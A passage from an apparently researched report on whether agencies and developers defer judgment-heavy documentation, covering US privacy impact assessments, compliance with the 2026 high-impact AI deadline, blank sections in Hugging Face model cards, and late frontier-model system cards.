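The other three systems looked for crop insurance fraud, financial crime and risky small-business loans. Each had an assessment, but none was complete. All three partly covered what information the system collected, who would receive it and how the agency would secure it. Only the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) tried to identify the choices that followed from its assessment. The IRS described its system's purpose, which was to help "identify potential criminal investigations", but did not analyze how it had reached its decisions.

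This comparison within documents supports the claim that agencies avoid judgment, though the sample is only three assessments. But agencies also missed easy steps that take no judgment about harm, such as getting a signature or putting a file on a website. Two of the three assessments lacked the chief information officer's review, and the crop insurance agency had not published its assessment, even though nothing in it was sensitive.

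Four of the five systems also had a security risk assessment, which does take judgment. Agencies may find this assessment easier to write because it mainly covers what outsiders could do to their systems, while a privacy assessment must also cover what the agencies themselves could do to people.

The small-business agency's explanation shows a difficulty with the deadline. The agency said its assessment of an earlier version of the system couldn't be more specific because it hadn't yet known how it would use the system or what form the system would take. An agency that writes its assessment early has little to describe, but by the time it knows the details, it can no longer change much about the system.

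Government-wide figures soon followed, but they were unreliable because the agencies had evidently not counted the same things. Agencies told the budget office that 16% of the systems covered in the 2006 financial year had no complete or current assessment. Bamberger and Mulligan found that the results varied widely between agencies. The Department of Defense lacked compliant assessments for 63% of its covered systems and Homeland Security for 76%, while the State Department reported having them for 151% of its systems and the housing department for 254%.

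Homeland Security's inspector general later checked the department's records directly, in *DHS Privacy Office Needs to Improve Oversight of Department-wide Activities* (2020). The Privacy Office had approved 5,361 threshold analyses and 360 full assessments between January 2014 and September 2019. Officials repeat the threshold analysis every few years and whenever a system changes, and an existing assessment may already cover the system, so these counts don't mean that the office screened out 93% of systems.

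The auditors checked whether the Privacy Office had kept the documents up to date, since a system can acquire new uses and risks after launch. Department policy requires a review at least every three years. Of the 3,548 threshold analyses from five parts of the department, 1,301 (37%) were overdue for review. The auditors sampled 250 of the overdue analyses, fifty from each part, and found that the Privacy Office had never reviewed 89 of them, with between 12 and 27 in each part.

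The main cause the auditors identified was the office's tracking software, which could not warn anyone that a review was due. Staff relied instead on other parts of the department to tell them when a system had changed. The office had not had a separate process for reviewing full assessments since 2014, because the growing volume had made one too burdensome. Of the 360 full assessments, 85 were more than three years old. Four of these, including one on monitoring social media, had gone unreviewed because their threshold analyses had expired. The auditors could not determine from the office's data what had happened with the other 81.

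The same audit allows a rough version of the hospital fire-door test, because it also covers a task that requires very little judgment. All Homeland Security staff must take an online privacy course each year. In 2019 about 32,000 people, or 12%, did not complete it on time, including 51% of staff at headquarters. Some of them may have finished late or left the department. These percentages aren't directly comparable with those for overdue reviews, but an organization where half of headquarters misses the deadline for a compulsory course probably has a general problem with follow-up. This weakens the case that its privacy reviews are overdue because they require judgment.

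GAO's *Privacy* (2022) surveyed the 24 large agencies covered by the Chief Financial Officers Act. Only six said they always started assessments early enough to affect the design of a system or programme. The other eighteen said they sometimes did. One agency reported frequently doing the assessment when the system was mostly or wholly complete. Outside experts told the auditors that a late assessment generally describes a programme "as is", with no chance of changing its direction.

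An agency also can't assess a system that its privacy staff don't know about. Twelve agencies said they were only sometimes aware of all the systems that needed an assessment, and one said it never was. The formal authorization that lets a federal system go live usually triggers the assessment, but a team can subscribe to a cloud service or put old software to a new use without going through that process. In 2021, GAO found that 13 of 14 agencies did not know which non-federal facial recognition systems their own employees were using. Such systems can go unassessed without anyone classifying them as harmless, because the privacy office never receives the threshold form.

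The agencies were reporting on themselves to Congress's auditors, so they had some reason to be generous. Still, 22 of the 24 considered the assessments generally beneficial for managing privacy risks, and 20 said the same about their effect on system design. Those numbers would probably be lower if officials thought the documents were worthless.

GAO also checked the agencies' written policies. All 24 agencies had defined what their privacy officials must do after a data breach, but only ten had fully developed a strategy for managing privacy risk, which should include a decision on how much risk the agency will tolerate. This difference fits the claim, but the support is weak because only eleven had defined the privacy office's role in workforce planning, which is a much less sensitive matter.

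Four years later, the budget office still had not issued new instructions for assessing systems that use AI, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The office asked for public comments in January 2024 and said that November that it had read them but had no plan yet for new guidance. It had given no further update by January 2026, and its most recent guidance on the assessments dated from 2016. A panel of twelve experts, including Mulligan, warned that agencies may do the assessments inconsistently and could introduce AI before dealing with the privacy problems. GAO reviewed only the guidance, not agencies' compliance, so the warning is about what might happen. Agencies must also assess high-impact AI under a separate requirement with its own deadline.

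### The passport and the visitor's form

In the mid-2000s, the State Department and Homeland Security produced very different privacy impact assessments for planned uses of the same technology, under the same legal duty. The technology was radio-frequency identification, in which a reader picks up data from a chip without touching it. The State Department wanted to put chips in American passports. Homeland Security wanted to put them in the arrival and departure form that foreign visitors carry, as part of the US-VISIT border-control programme. Both departments had an obvious risk to discuss, since a stranger with a reader might be able to pick up the signal.

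The State Department's assessment was a page and a half long. Its seven paragraphs did not cover the technical design, the alternatives, the risks or how to reduce them. Homeland Security's assessments totalled 48 single-spaced pages and covered the system's architecture, the threats to privacy, the countermeasures, the reasons for the design and a plan for adding protections later. The visitor's chip held only a number linked to the visitor's details in a government database.

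The passport assessment was typical of the State Department. The Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, told a Senate committee that most of the department's assessments were one or two pages long, while those at agencies such as Homeland Security were 25 to 35 pages long (CDT, 2008).

Bamberger and Mulligan attribute the contrast to internal structure, culture, personnel and professional expertise, along with independence and outside pressure. Congress created the first statutory privacy office in a federal agency at Homeland Security, according to a U.S. House hearing record. The office's head, Nuala O'Connor Kelly, prepared a US-VISIT assessment, according to an earlier House hearing. The border programme therefore had a senior official whose main job was privacy and whose position did not depend on the programme. That is still unusual. In 2022, half of the 24 agencies in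 GAO's survey had given the senior privacy role to their chief information officer or that officer's deputy, who also has to get systems running.

Outside pressure came from Congress, the public and a data privacy advisory committee. US-VISIT was also prominent from the start. Route Fifty's *Serious about privacy* (2004) lists it among the high-profile projects that had repeatedly worked to improve their privacy reviews.

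But the State Department's chip passport also drew complaints about security and privacy, and the department adopted it only after significant changes. Outside pressure therefore seems to have improved the passport but not the assessment. CDT wrote to the Secretary of State in May 2007 to complain about the quality of the department's assessments and never received a reply.

The two cases differ in too many ways to show which feature mattered most. It is also uncertain how much the longer document achieved. Homeland Security abandoned the visitor chips in February 2007 because they could not meet the programme's main objective, tracking who had left the country. A chip in a form can show that the form crossed the border but not whether the right person was carrying it. Bamberger and Mulligan believe that the assessment process and the scrutiny around it contributed greatly to this decision,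 but the department might have reached it from the test results alone.

Even this model assessment was not published especially early. DHS first released it on 4 January 2004, together with the initial deployment of US-VISIT, and updated it as the programme grew. The public therefore could not use it to influence the initial design. The date doesn't prove that the work came late, because DHS may have finished a draft well before publishing it.

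In the government-wide figures, Homeland Security had no compliant assessment for 76% of its covered systems, despite its strong privacy office and 48-page assessment. The State Department, whose assessment ran a page and a half, claimed more than 100% coverage. Counting finished documents would therefore have ranked the two departments in the wrong order for quality. Homeland Security's record also suggests that a capable office puts its effort into the systems people are watching. The system that raised the hardest questions received the most thorough assessment, while routine systems went without. This counts against the simplest version of the claim that organizations defer or template their hardest documents.

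### Ignorance, short staffing or avoidance

An assessment may be missing because nobody knew it was necessary, nobody had time to write it, or somebody preferred not to. The audits contain good evidence of the first cause. Transportation officials told GAO in 2022 that programme offices sometimes did not know about the privacy requirements and went ahead until somebody referred them to the privacy officer. The 2005 audit found that two agencies had followed an outdated version of the guidance.

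Ignorance is also the easiest of the three to check, because auditors can look for evidence that somebody communicated the rule. Homeland Security's inspector general did this for a related duty to send agreements on sharing personal information to the Privacy Office for approval. Of the five parts of the department that the auditors examined, four had sent none and the fifth had sent only some. Three of the five had more than 2,000 agreements between them. One official believed there was no such duty, and another had heard about it informally at a meeting but had not acted on it. The auditors concluded that the Privacy Office had not communicated the rule effectively. The lapse mattered, because one privacy officer who began to review all the agreements in their part of the department found four major privacy incidents.

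Staff shortages are a plausible cause but harder to establish. Twenty-one of the 24 agencies in the 2022 survey said that a lack of resources made privacy work difficult, and Homeland Security reported that 35% of the positions in its Privacy Office were vacant. Auditors can verify a vacancy rate, but GAO did not check whether well-staffed agencies finished more assessments on time than poorly staffed ones. Staffing is also partly a choice. "Competing priorities" at the FBI meant that somebody had decided the team's other work came first. *Privacy* (2006), an earlier GAO testimony, attributed uneven compliance to ambiguous guidance, lack of awareness and "lack of priority".

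Auditors report almost nothing about deliberate avoidance. Officials are unlikely to tell an auditor that they put off an assessment because they disliked what it would reveal. Most of the allegations come from campaigners, particularly the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2024). In comments to the budget office, EPIC described an immigration programme that tracked people with ankle monitors and a facial recognition app. The programme ran for nearly twenty years without its own assessment, and the immigration agency maintained that an existing assessment of another system covered it. EPIC calls this a loophole, but reusing an assessment is legitimate when the risks are the same. An independent reviewer could have examined the technology to determine whether they were the same here.

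Few outsiders can force an agency to produce a privacy impact assessment. Bamberger and Mulligan credit much of the success of environmental impact statements to judges who were willing to halt projects. Section 208 has no procedure for public comment, and in 2006 a federal court let the government withhold draft assessments because they preceded a decision. EPIC has sued several agencies for failing to produce assessments, but courts have generally held that it lacks standing, the legal right to bring the case. An agency therefore runs less legal risk by skipping a privacy assessment than by skipping an environmental one.

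Internal records can rule out some explanations. In 2013 EPIC used a freedom-of-information request to obtain FBI emails from 2012 about a programme for reading vehicle licence plates. The emails indicated that the bureau had to complete and publish a privacy impact assessment, and that a draft existed. When EPIC sued in 2015 for all the bureau's unpublished assessments, it received hundreds of pages but no assessment of the programme. Somebody at the FBI knew about the duty and had started the work, so ignorance can't be the explanation. The emails don't show whether the author ran out of time or a superior preferred to leave the draft unfinished.

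## What happened when US agencies had to assess their high-impact AI by April 2026?

The White House set a stricter rule for AI than for privacy assessments. On 3 April 2025 Russell Vought, director of the Office of Management and Budget, issued *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memorandum better known as M-25-21. It gave agencies a year to adopt a set of safety practices for their riskiest AI systems or switch those systems off. The memorandum does not cover national security systems, and it exempts intelligence agencies from the practices.

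### What the rule requires

A use of AI is "high-impact" if its output "serves as a principal basis" for a decision or action that significantly affects people's rights, safety, or access to things such as housing, credit, jobs and government services. The memorandum lists fifteen kinds of use that agencies must presume to be high-impact, including medical diagnosis, hiring, facial recognition in police work and the detection of benefit fraud. An official can rebut the presumption by explaining in writing to the agency's chief AI officer why a particular system doesn't meet the definition.

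An agency must test each high-impact system before deployment, complete an impact assessment, monitor performance, train the operators, provide human oversight, let people appeal where appropriate, and take feedback from users and the public. The impact assessment, which takes the most judgment, must cover the expected benefit, whether the data suit the purpose, and the possible harm to privacy and civil rights. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system then reviews the assessment, and an official signs to accept the risk.

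An agency that had not done all this by 3 April 2026 had to "safely discontinue" the AI, but it could avoid some or all of the requirements in three ways. Pilots are exempt if they are small and short and the chief AI officer certifies them. The chief AI officer can also waive a practice for one system, after finding in writing that the practice would increase the overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. And a system that isn't high-impact needs none of the practices. As with categorical exclusions in environmental review, the agency itself decides whether it has to do the work.

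Agencies had had two years to prepare, because the Biden administration introduced similar practices in March 2024. Under those earlier rules, the budget office granted year-long extensions for 206 uses, according to BABL AI's *Federal Agencies Double AI Use Cases in 2024*. The difficulties agencies cited included independent evaluations and impact assessments. This fits the claim that organizations put off the documents that need judgment, although these are also among the slowest and most expensive of the required tasks.

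### Easy and hard duties for 445 systems

Agencies also publish a yearly inventory of their AI uses, in which they report on each practice separately, so readers of the 2025 inventory can compare easy and hard duties for the same system with the same deadline. The inventory covers 3,611 uses at 41 agencies, and the agencies labelled 445 of those uses high-impact. The budget office combined the agencies' lists in spring 2026, but many entries predate the changes agencies made around the deadline.

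*The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, by the website AI Analytics, tabulates the answers for the 445 systems. The last column below gives the established practices as a share of all answers except "not applicable".

| Practice | Established | In progress | Not applicable | Blank | Share established |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public feedback | 47 | 81 | – | 317 | 37% |
| Testing | 45 | 82 | – | 318 | 35% |
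| Operator training | 45 | 82 | – | 318 | 35% |
| Monitoring | 40 | 87 | – | 318 | 31% |
| Fail-safe | 37 | 81 | 10 | 317 | 31% |
| Independent review | 37 | 90 | – | 318 | 29% |
| Impact assessment | 37 | 91 | – | 317 | 29% |
| Appeals | 16 | 78 | 34 | 317 | 17% |

About 71% of the systems have a blank in every row, but most of these blanks may reflect the reporting rules rather than evasion. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* required only fully deployed high-impact uses to fill in these fields, and many of the 445 systems were still pilots or in development.

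A companion list from the same website, *The vendor field, exactly as agencies reported it*, lets readers check this for the 115 systems whose agencies named a vendor. The appeals entry is blank for only five of the 99 deployed systems on the list, but for 14 of the 16 that were not fully deployed.

The list isn't a random sample, and it includes nothing from the Department of Veterans Affairs, which had 215 of the 445 systems. Agencies answered the question about appeals for only 32 systems outside the list. Even if all 32 belonged to Veterans Affairs, the department left at least 183 of the 317 blanks. It had probably deployed fewer than half of its systems, so it didn't have to give most of those answers, but it evidently left the form empty for most of its deployed systems too.

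The blanks are therefore little evidence of whether agencies avoid the fields that require judgment, because an agency that skips the whole form leaves both the training field and the impact assessment field empty. A blank also doesn't mean "no", since an agency may have done the work without reporting it.

Among the systems with an answer, agencies had established testing for 45 of 127 (35%) and completed an impact assessment for 37 of 128 (29%). The difference is in the predicted direction, but eight more completed assessments would have removed it. Agencies had an appeals process for 16 of the 94 systems where they thought one applied (17%), the lowest rate by a wide margin. But an appeals process is a service, not a judgment-heavy document. It takes staff time and lets outsiders overturn the agency's decisions, so cost or loss of control could explain the low rate just as well.

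The Justice Department's answers weaken the comparison further. It gave the same answer on appeals, "in progress", for all 51 of its deployed systems on the vendor list. These systems include Clearview AI's facial recognition, a cabinet that dispenses medicine in federal prisons, and text-to-speech software for accessibility. The answer may be accurate if the department was building a single appeals process for all of them. But it doesn't vary with how the systems can affect people, and the department accounts for at least 51 of the 78 "in progress" answers in that row.

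Early in 2026, the FBI, which is part of Justice, had nine high-impact AI uses and had not completed the impact assessment for any of them, Hansen reported for the trade outlet MeriTalk. The FBI's fail-safes and monitoring were also unfinished, and other parts of Justice reported much the same. Because the bureau was behind on all of this work, including the parts that needed little judgment, the missing assessments support the claim less strongly than they would on their own.

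Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) is a clearer case of deferral. In May 2025, a month after Vought's memorandum, its officers began using Mobile Fortify, an app that identifies people from their faces and fingerprints. Eight months later, ICE was still working on the impact assessment and had not identified the app's potential impacts, according to the government technology news site FedScoop (*ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security*, 2026).

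### What agencies did at the deadline

Shortly after the 3 April 2026 deadline, FedScoop asked 28 agencies how they had complied. The results, reported in *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, ranged from full compliance to no response. Veterans Affairs had filled in all nine risk fields for its 90 deployed high-impact uses, including tools that help doctors review colonoscopies and breast exams. It had retired four others or moved them back to pre-deployment. This is a substantial counterexample to the pattern of deferring the hardest documents. The department had the most high-impact systems and had left the most fields blank, but by its own account it completed the hard fields along with the easy ones once the deadline arrived.

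The Department of Labor told reporters that it had paused or discontinued every use that fell short. NASA said its one high-impact system had proper guardrails, but its inventory listed monitoring as in progress and the independent review as incomplete. Justice, Homeland Security, Transportation, Commerce, and Health and Human Services had posted no update and did not respond.

Other agencies stopped classifying some of their systems as high-impact. The Department of Energy reclassified two Microsoft Copilot products at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) reclassified a records management system. The EPA still had outstanding requirements for its one deployed high-impact use. The timing is suspicious, because reclassifying the systems removed the requirements just as they fell due. But Copilot is mostly a general office assistant, so its original classification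 was probably a mistake unless the laboratory's staff relied on it for decisions about safety.

Hardly any agencies used waivers. FedScoop found one at the Department of Energy, which excused a document search tool at Los Alamos from independent review even though the department had classified the tool as not high-impact. Relabelling a system as not high-impact is easier than getting a waiver, which may be why it was more common. The chief AI officer has to approve a waiver personally and recertify it every year, while a less senior official can relabel a system.

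Homeland Security posted its update in July, more than three months late. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) reports that the update filled in most of the missing fields but made several changes without explanation. ICE reclassified a licence plate reader as a pilot, although it had been in operation since September 2025, and deleted its safeguard entries. Customs and Border Protection downgraded a tool that verifies travellers' identities and deleted its entries too. That tool had been one of only 14 systems on the vendor list with an established appeals process, so the need to create one doesn't explain the downgrade. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology objected that downgrades need the most explanation of any decision but were getting the least.

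ICE also retired its "Hurricane Score", which it had used since 2019 to rate how likely noncitizens were to abscond while their cases were pending. Outside analysts could only guess why, but if ICE retired the score because it could not pass an assessment, the rule worked as intended.

### The "principal basis" test

The inventory contains 445 high-impact systems and another 110 that fell into a category presumed to be high-impact but that agencies determined were not. Homeland Security listed 46 such systems in January, usually on the grounds that the AI supports a decision but isn't the principal basis for it. One is ELITE, a Palantir tool that extracts information for immigration officers from records such as warrants. The department argued that the tool produces only standardized addresses. Those addresses can still affect whose home officers visit, even though they don't settle whether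 officers may arrest somebody.

The test is hard to apply because the result depends on how people use the system. Suppose software flags loan applications as probably fraudulent, and an official must approve each flag. The software is the principal basis for the decision if the official approves two hundred flags a day without opening a file, but not if the official reads each file and reaches an independent conclusion. The agency has to find out what the official actually does, which a good impact assessment would investigate. Vought's memorandum partly addresses this problem because it says a use can be high-impact with or without human oversight.

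Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, would prefer to ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process at all, which she told FedScoop is much easier to determine (*Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*). This test would also cover many more systems, including some that need no assessment.

The Department of Health and Human Services shows how little an outsider can check about an agency's risk labels. FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS’s AI uses are ‘high impact’* found that the department classified two of its nearly 450 AI uses as high-impact and rejected the presumption that 13 more were. In 2024, the department had given one of the Biden-era risk labels to a tool for reports about the safety of children released from its care. The tool was supposed to recommend which reports to handle first. A very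 similar entry in 2025 mentions only extracting data and checking that forms are complete. If the department dropped the recommendations, the risk fell and the new label may be right. If it changed only the description, this is an example of narrowing.

Agencies kept the labels on most systems. *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), from the Washington think tank Brookings, matched more than 1,000 uses across the 2024 and 2025 inventories by agency and name. Of those that agencies had flagged as risky in 2024, 175 (85%) were still high-impact a year later. Agencies downgraded 32, more than half of them on the principal basis test, and upgraded eight. This is good evidence against widespread relabelling, at least before the deadline. The analysts compared labels and did not examine the systems, so the study does not show whether the 32 downgrades were correct.

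### Changes since August 2026

The Office of Personnel Management, which sets federal hiring policy, complained in *Hey Siri, Hire a Federal Employee* that agencies were "overly cautious" in interpreting the high-impact standard. If so, some agencies were assessing systems they could have screened out as not high-impact.

The office's director, Scott Kupor, sent agencies new advice on 27 August. Kupor's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (2026) treats several common uses, including software that screens résumés, as generally not high-impact if an official independently reviews the underlying record. Where officials just approve the AI's output, the agency must treat the use as high-impact, whatever its written procedures say. Kupor also attached model wording for agencies' determinations. This could help agencies that have checked how their staff work, but an agency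 could just as easily paste it in without checking.

An independent reviewer has since disagreed with one such decision. In September the inspector general of the Small Business Administration examined a pilot programme to detect fraud in pandemic loans, which the agency had left out of its inventory. Managers maintained that the system was not high-impact, even though it might flag loans as fraudulent. FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026) reports that the inspector general considered it high-impact and found that the agency had no process for identifying such uses. The agency had also neglected simpler duties, posting its first AI inventory two months late and failing to convene its AI governance board. It accepted all six of the inspector general's recommendations.

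## Which parts of AI model cards are left blank?

In the federal AI inventory, an agency that left one field blank usually left the whole form blank, so the gaps revealed little about the role of judgment. Model cards on Hugging Face, a website where developers publish AI models for others to download, allow a better comparison because many developers fill in some sections and leave others empty. The site holds hundreds of thousands of cards. No law requires a card for most of these models, so penalties can't explain much of the difference in how often developers fill in each section.

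### What a model card should contain

Margaret Mitchell, then at Google, and several colleagues proposed the model card in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018). They worried that people were deploying models with no way to learn beforehand where the models would fail. Their card has nine sections: model details, intended use, factors that affect performance, metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative analyses, ethical considerations, and caveats and recommendations. They also recommended that developers report test results separately for different groups of people. A smile detector, for instance, could be right 95% of the time overall and still do badly on older men.

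Hugging Face's *Annotated Model Card Template* puts most of the ethical material under "Bias, Risks, and Limitations" and adds a section on environmental impact. Hugging Face recommends that the developer describe the training procedure and that a "sociotechnic", such as a lawyer or sociologist who understands how technology affects society, write about bias and risks. A company may employ both. But *Responsible AI in the OSS* (Chakraborti, Prestoza and colleagues, 2025) reports that individuals had contributed about 88% of the 456,545 ready-to-use models on Hugging Face in June 2024, and few of them are likely to have a sociologist to consult. Developers can also publish a model with an incomplete card or no card.

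### What developers fill in

The usual baseline is *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024), which covers the public models on Hugging Face as of 1 October 2022. Of 74,970 models, 32,111 (43%) had a card, and those models accounted for 90.5% of downloads. A keyword search of the cards' headings and text, using terms such as "CO2" for environmental impact, found a training section in 74.3% of the cards, limitations in 17.4%, evaluation in 15.4%, a citation in 14.4% and environmental impact in 2.0%.

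As the claim predicts, developers described how they built the model and wrote little about where it fails. But the claim doesn't predict that they would supply evaluation results and citations slightly less often than limitations, which take more judgment. Many models have no paper to cite, which may explain the missing citations but doesn't explain the missing evaluations.

Software also wrote many of the training sections. Hugging Face's training library can generate a draft card that lists the settings of the training run under the sentence "The following hyperparameters were used during training", which Liang and colleagues give as typical of these sections. The draft's section on intended uses and limitations contains only "More information needed". A developer who uploads the draft unchanged publishes a full training section and an empty limitations section without having decided to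 leave the limitations out.

Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) collected 461,181 model cards in July 2024 for *The AI Model Risk Catalog* and found that 64,116 (14%) had a section on risks, limitations or similar topics. In 52,983 of those sections, developers had left the default placeholder text, which asks for a description of the risks. Only 9,668 cards, about 2% of the total, described any actual risk. The team used the same method on the 2022 cards and found actual risk descriptions in 4,179, or about 13%.

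More developers wrote about risk in 2024 than in 2022, but the number of cards grew fourteenfold over the same period. Hugging Face contributed to that growth by offering authors ready-made text to start from, which its *User Studies* credits with increasing the number of cards. The company hoped authors would add to the text, but evidently most didn't.

Copying was even more common than in the pipeline assessments. Rao and colleagues found that 96% of the risk sections were exact duplicates, and removing the copies left 2,672 cards with distinct content. Some of this copying is legitimate, because thousands of models are lightly altered versions of a few popular ones and share their faults. If the original model invents facts, the altered version probably will too. But a developer who retrains a model to give medical advice creates risks that the original section doesn't cover.

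Chakraborti and colleagues independently found nearly the same figure. They scanned the 456,545 ready-to-use models, discarded placeholder text, and found evaluation results for 15.9%, risks or limitations for 2.2% and carbon emissions for 0.7%. Developers had documented evaluation seven times as often as risk. Of the large counts, this one best supports the claim, although the team also accepted evaluation results from a model's metadata, which training software can fill in.

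The newest large count, *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026), covers the 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads. It used a tool that turns each model's card and metadata into a machine-readable list of components. The tool found technical limitations for 16.7% of the models and a safety-risk assessment for 9.8%. It found no statement of intended use for any of them, which can't be right, because Liang and colleagues had analyzed many such statements. The tool's low figures may therefore reflect text it failed to recognize.

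The three counts use different methods and different sets of models, so comparisons within a column of the table below are more reliable than comparisons between columns.

| Content | Liang and colleagues (32,111 cards, 2022) | Chakraborti and colleagues (456,545 models, 2024) | Erfan and colleagues (97,940 models, 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | – | 25.4% (settings), 39.4% (datasets) |
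| Evaluation | 15.4% | 15.9% | – |
| Limitations or risks | 17.4% | 2.2% | 16.7% (limitations), 9.8% (safety risks) |
| Citation or paper | 14.4% | – | 13.5% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 0.7% | 0.02% |

Cards for the most popular models look much better. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, studied the 500 most-downloaded models in January 2026 and found a card for 99.6% of them and safety-specific fields for 75.2%. They searched for safety-related keywords, so a single line could count. Many of the safety sections were general disclaimers, such as a warning that the model "may generate harmful content", with no description of how the developer had tested the model or what had gone wrong. No later event could prove such a warning false. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) describes a similar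 pattern in a sample of 100 cards. More than 90% covered the model's architecture and evaluation metrics, while about 65% covered safety evaluation, often superficially.

Even developers who describe real risks leave some out. Rao and colleagues compared the risks in model cards with harms in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI failures. Malicious use, such as fraud with faked videos, made up 22% of the recorded harms but only 4% of the risks that developers mentioned, and developers wrote far more about bias and technical failure. The omission may be unintentional, since developers can test for bias themselves but can't observe what a fraudster will do. The gap may also partly reflect the database, which covers all kinds of AI and depends on what journalists report.

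### Measurement, cost and legal risk

Environmental impact was the section least often filled in in the 2022 and 2024 counts, and it was almost entirely missing in the 2026 count, although completing it takes very little judgment. The template has fields for the hardware type, hours of use, cloud provider, region and carbon emitted, and it links to a calculator that estimates the carbon from the other four. If developers skipped sections only because they required judgment, this one should be among the most complete.

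Missing data is a better explanation for the blank environmental sections. A developer who didn't record training hours at the time may be unable to reconstruct them later. Of the 32,111 cards Liang and colleagues studied, 639 had an environmental section. Model-building tools that record the data automatically had apparently produced 542 of those, leaving 97. Such tools can log electricity use but can't determine whether a model is safe for screening job applicants, so automation may widen the gap between easy and hard sections even if developers are no more reluctant to write the hard ones than before.

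Disclosing facts can also be risky. *When Models Meet Users* (2026) cites a study of 159,000 Hugging Face models in which 14% disclosed their training datasets and 18% reported information on bias. Developers know which data they used to train a model, so the difficulty of making a judgment can't explain why they leave it out. They may fear a copyright claim or not want to help competitors. These figures are evidence that factual fields aren't always filled in more often than fields that require judgment.

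The time needed to write a card seems less important, at least for popular models. In an experiment, a Hugging Face employee wrote detailed cards for 42 widely used models that had little or no documentation. Each card took about 40 minutes. The employee was an AI researcher with experience with model cards, and probably couldn't have tested the models in that time, so a thorough risk section would take longer. But 40 minutes is short compared with the time it takes to build a model that thousands of people download.

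### Whether readers want the hard sections

Users often ask questions that a complete model card would answer, which weakens the case for skipping sections on the grounds that nobody reads them. In *Answering User Questions about Machine Learning Models through Standardized Model Cards*, Toma, Grewal and Bezemer studied discussion pages for Hugging Face models. From 11,278 discussions containing questions, they drew a random sample with 419 questions and matched each one to the part of a standard card where the answer would belong. A card that followed the template would have answered 178 of them, or 42.5%.

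Nearly half of those 178 questions were about model details such as the licence or the training process, and another 27 were about training data. None belonged under ethical considerations or caveats. Users were asking for more of the material that developers already supply most often. Ten people asked about uses outside the model's intended scope, which is closer to asking about its limits.

The sample is biased towards people who have already chosen a model and are trying to get it running. Somebody comparing models for a hospital might read the limitations without posting a question, and a patient whom the model misclassifies is unlikely to know that the page exists. By contrast, the eight respondents to Hugging Face's own survey ranked "Bias, Risks and Limitations" second among the sections they would read first. But their ranking nearly matched the order in which the questionnaire listed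 the sections, so it may partly reflect the layout. The survey is more useful as evidence of which sections are hard to write. Respondents agreed that the hardest were those on uses and on limitations and risks, which supports the judgment explanation directly, though the evidence is thin.

The 42 new cards were a small test of whether documentation attracts users. Liang and colleagues published them in two batches and compared the models' downloads in the three weeks before and after publication with those of similar models. Downloads of the 16 models in the second batch rose by 29%, while the 26 in the first did no better than the comparison group. The first batch's three weeks included Thanksgiving, which may have hidden an effect, but a rise in only one of two batches is weak evidence for a developer to act on.

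### Popularity and competition

Popular datasets have fuller documentation, as we would expect if attention makes developers more careful. *Navigating Dataset Documentation in ML* covers all 7,433 dataset cards on Hugging Face at the time. Among the 100 most-downloaded datasets, 86.0% had every recommended section completed, compared with 7.9% of datasets with no downloads. Even so, "Considerations for Using the Data", which covers social impact, bias and limitations, made up only 2.1% of the text, while the dataset description made up 36.2%. A short section can be adequate, but counting completed sections doesn't distinguish short ones from long ones.

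Model cards partly follow the same pattern. In 2022, 39% of the 100 most popular cards had a limitations section, more than twice the overall rate. But among the top 500 in 2026, Chae and colleagues found almost no relationship between downloads and the number of governance-related keywords. The developer mattered much more, with Meta and Google using more safety-related terms than Alibaba's Qwen team. Popularity may separate serious projects from abandoned ones but make little difference among the serious ones.

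Competition may make documentation worse. Chakraborti and colleagues analyzed a smaller group of open-source projects for which they had full information. (The abstract gives 7,902 projects, but the statistical tables give 7,092.) Projects with evaluation results had about two and a half times the odds of also having a risk section. But among the 789 projects that had entered the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of language models by test scores, the more accurate models were less likely to have a risk section. An increase in accuracy of one standard deviation was associated with 53.4% lower odds, after adjustment for model size, team size and other features.

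Only 8.7% of the leaderboard projects, or about 69, had a risk section, so the estimate rests on few cases. People who compete for leaderboard positions may also be people who would write little documentation anyway. The result is still evidence against the excuse that developers lack the skill to describe risks, because the builders of the best models presumably understood their models well. The team did not find significantly more risk documentation in either analysis for medical, legal or financial models, where mistakes can do the most harm.

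### Late and missing system cards

Most Hugging Face developers are individuals, but frontier developers employ teams to test models and write up the results. Their reports are called both "system cards" and "model cards" (*Frontier AI Auditing*, 2026) and can run to more than a hundred pages. Since 2025, complaints have mainly been about reports that came out late or not at all.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, to the public on 25 March 2025 without a model card. Tulsee Doshi, Gemini's head of product, told TechCrunch that Google considered the release "experimental" and would publish a card once the model was generally available. She added that Google had already tested the model's safety. Google published a six-page card on 16 April, but outside experts complained that it had too little detail for them to assess the model's risks. In August, 60 British parliamentarians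 accused Google of breaking the transparency promises it had made at a 2024 AI summit in Seoul. Google said it was keeping them.

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on 14 April 2025 and told TechCrunch that the model would have no system card because it was "not a frontier model". This is an example of screening out. Johannes Heidecke, the company's head of safety systems, defended the decision in May, saying that GPT-4.1 introduced no new ways of interacting with a model and was less intelligent than OpenAI's o3, which did have a system card. His argument is sound if o3's risks were at least as great in every respect, but a reader needs test results for both models to check that.

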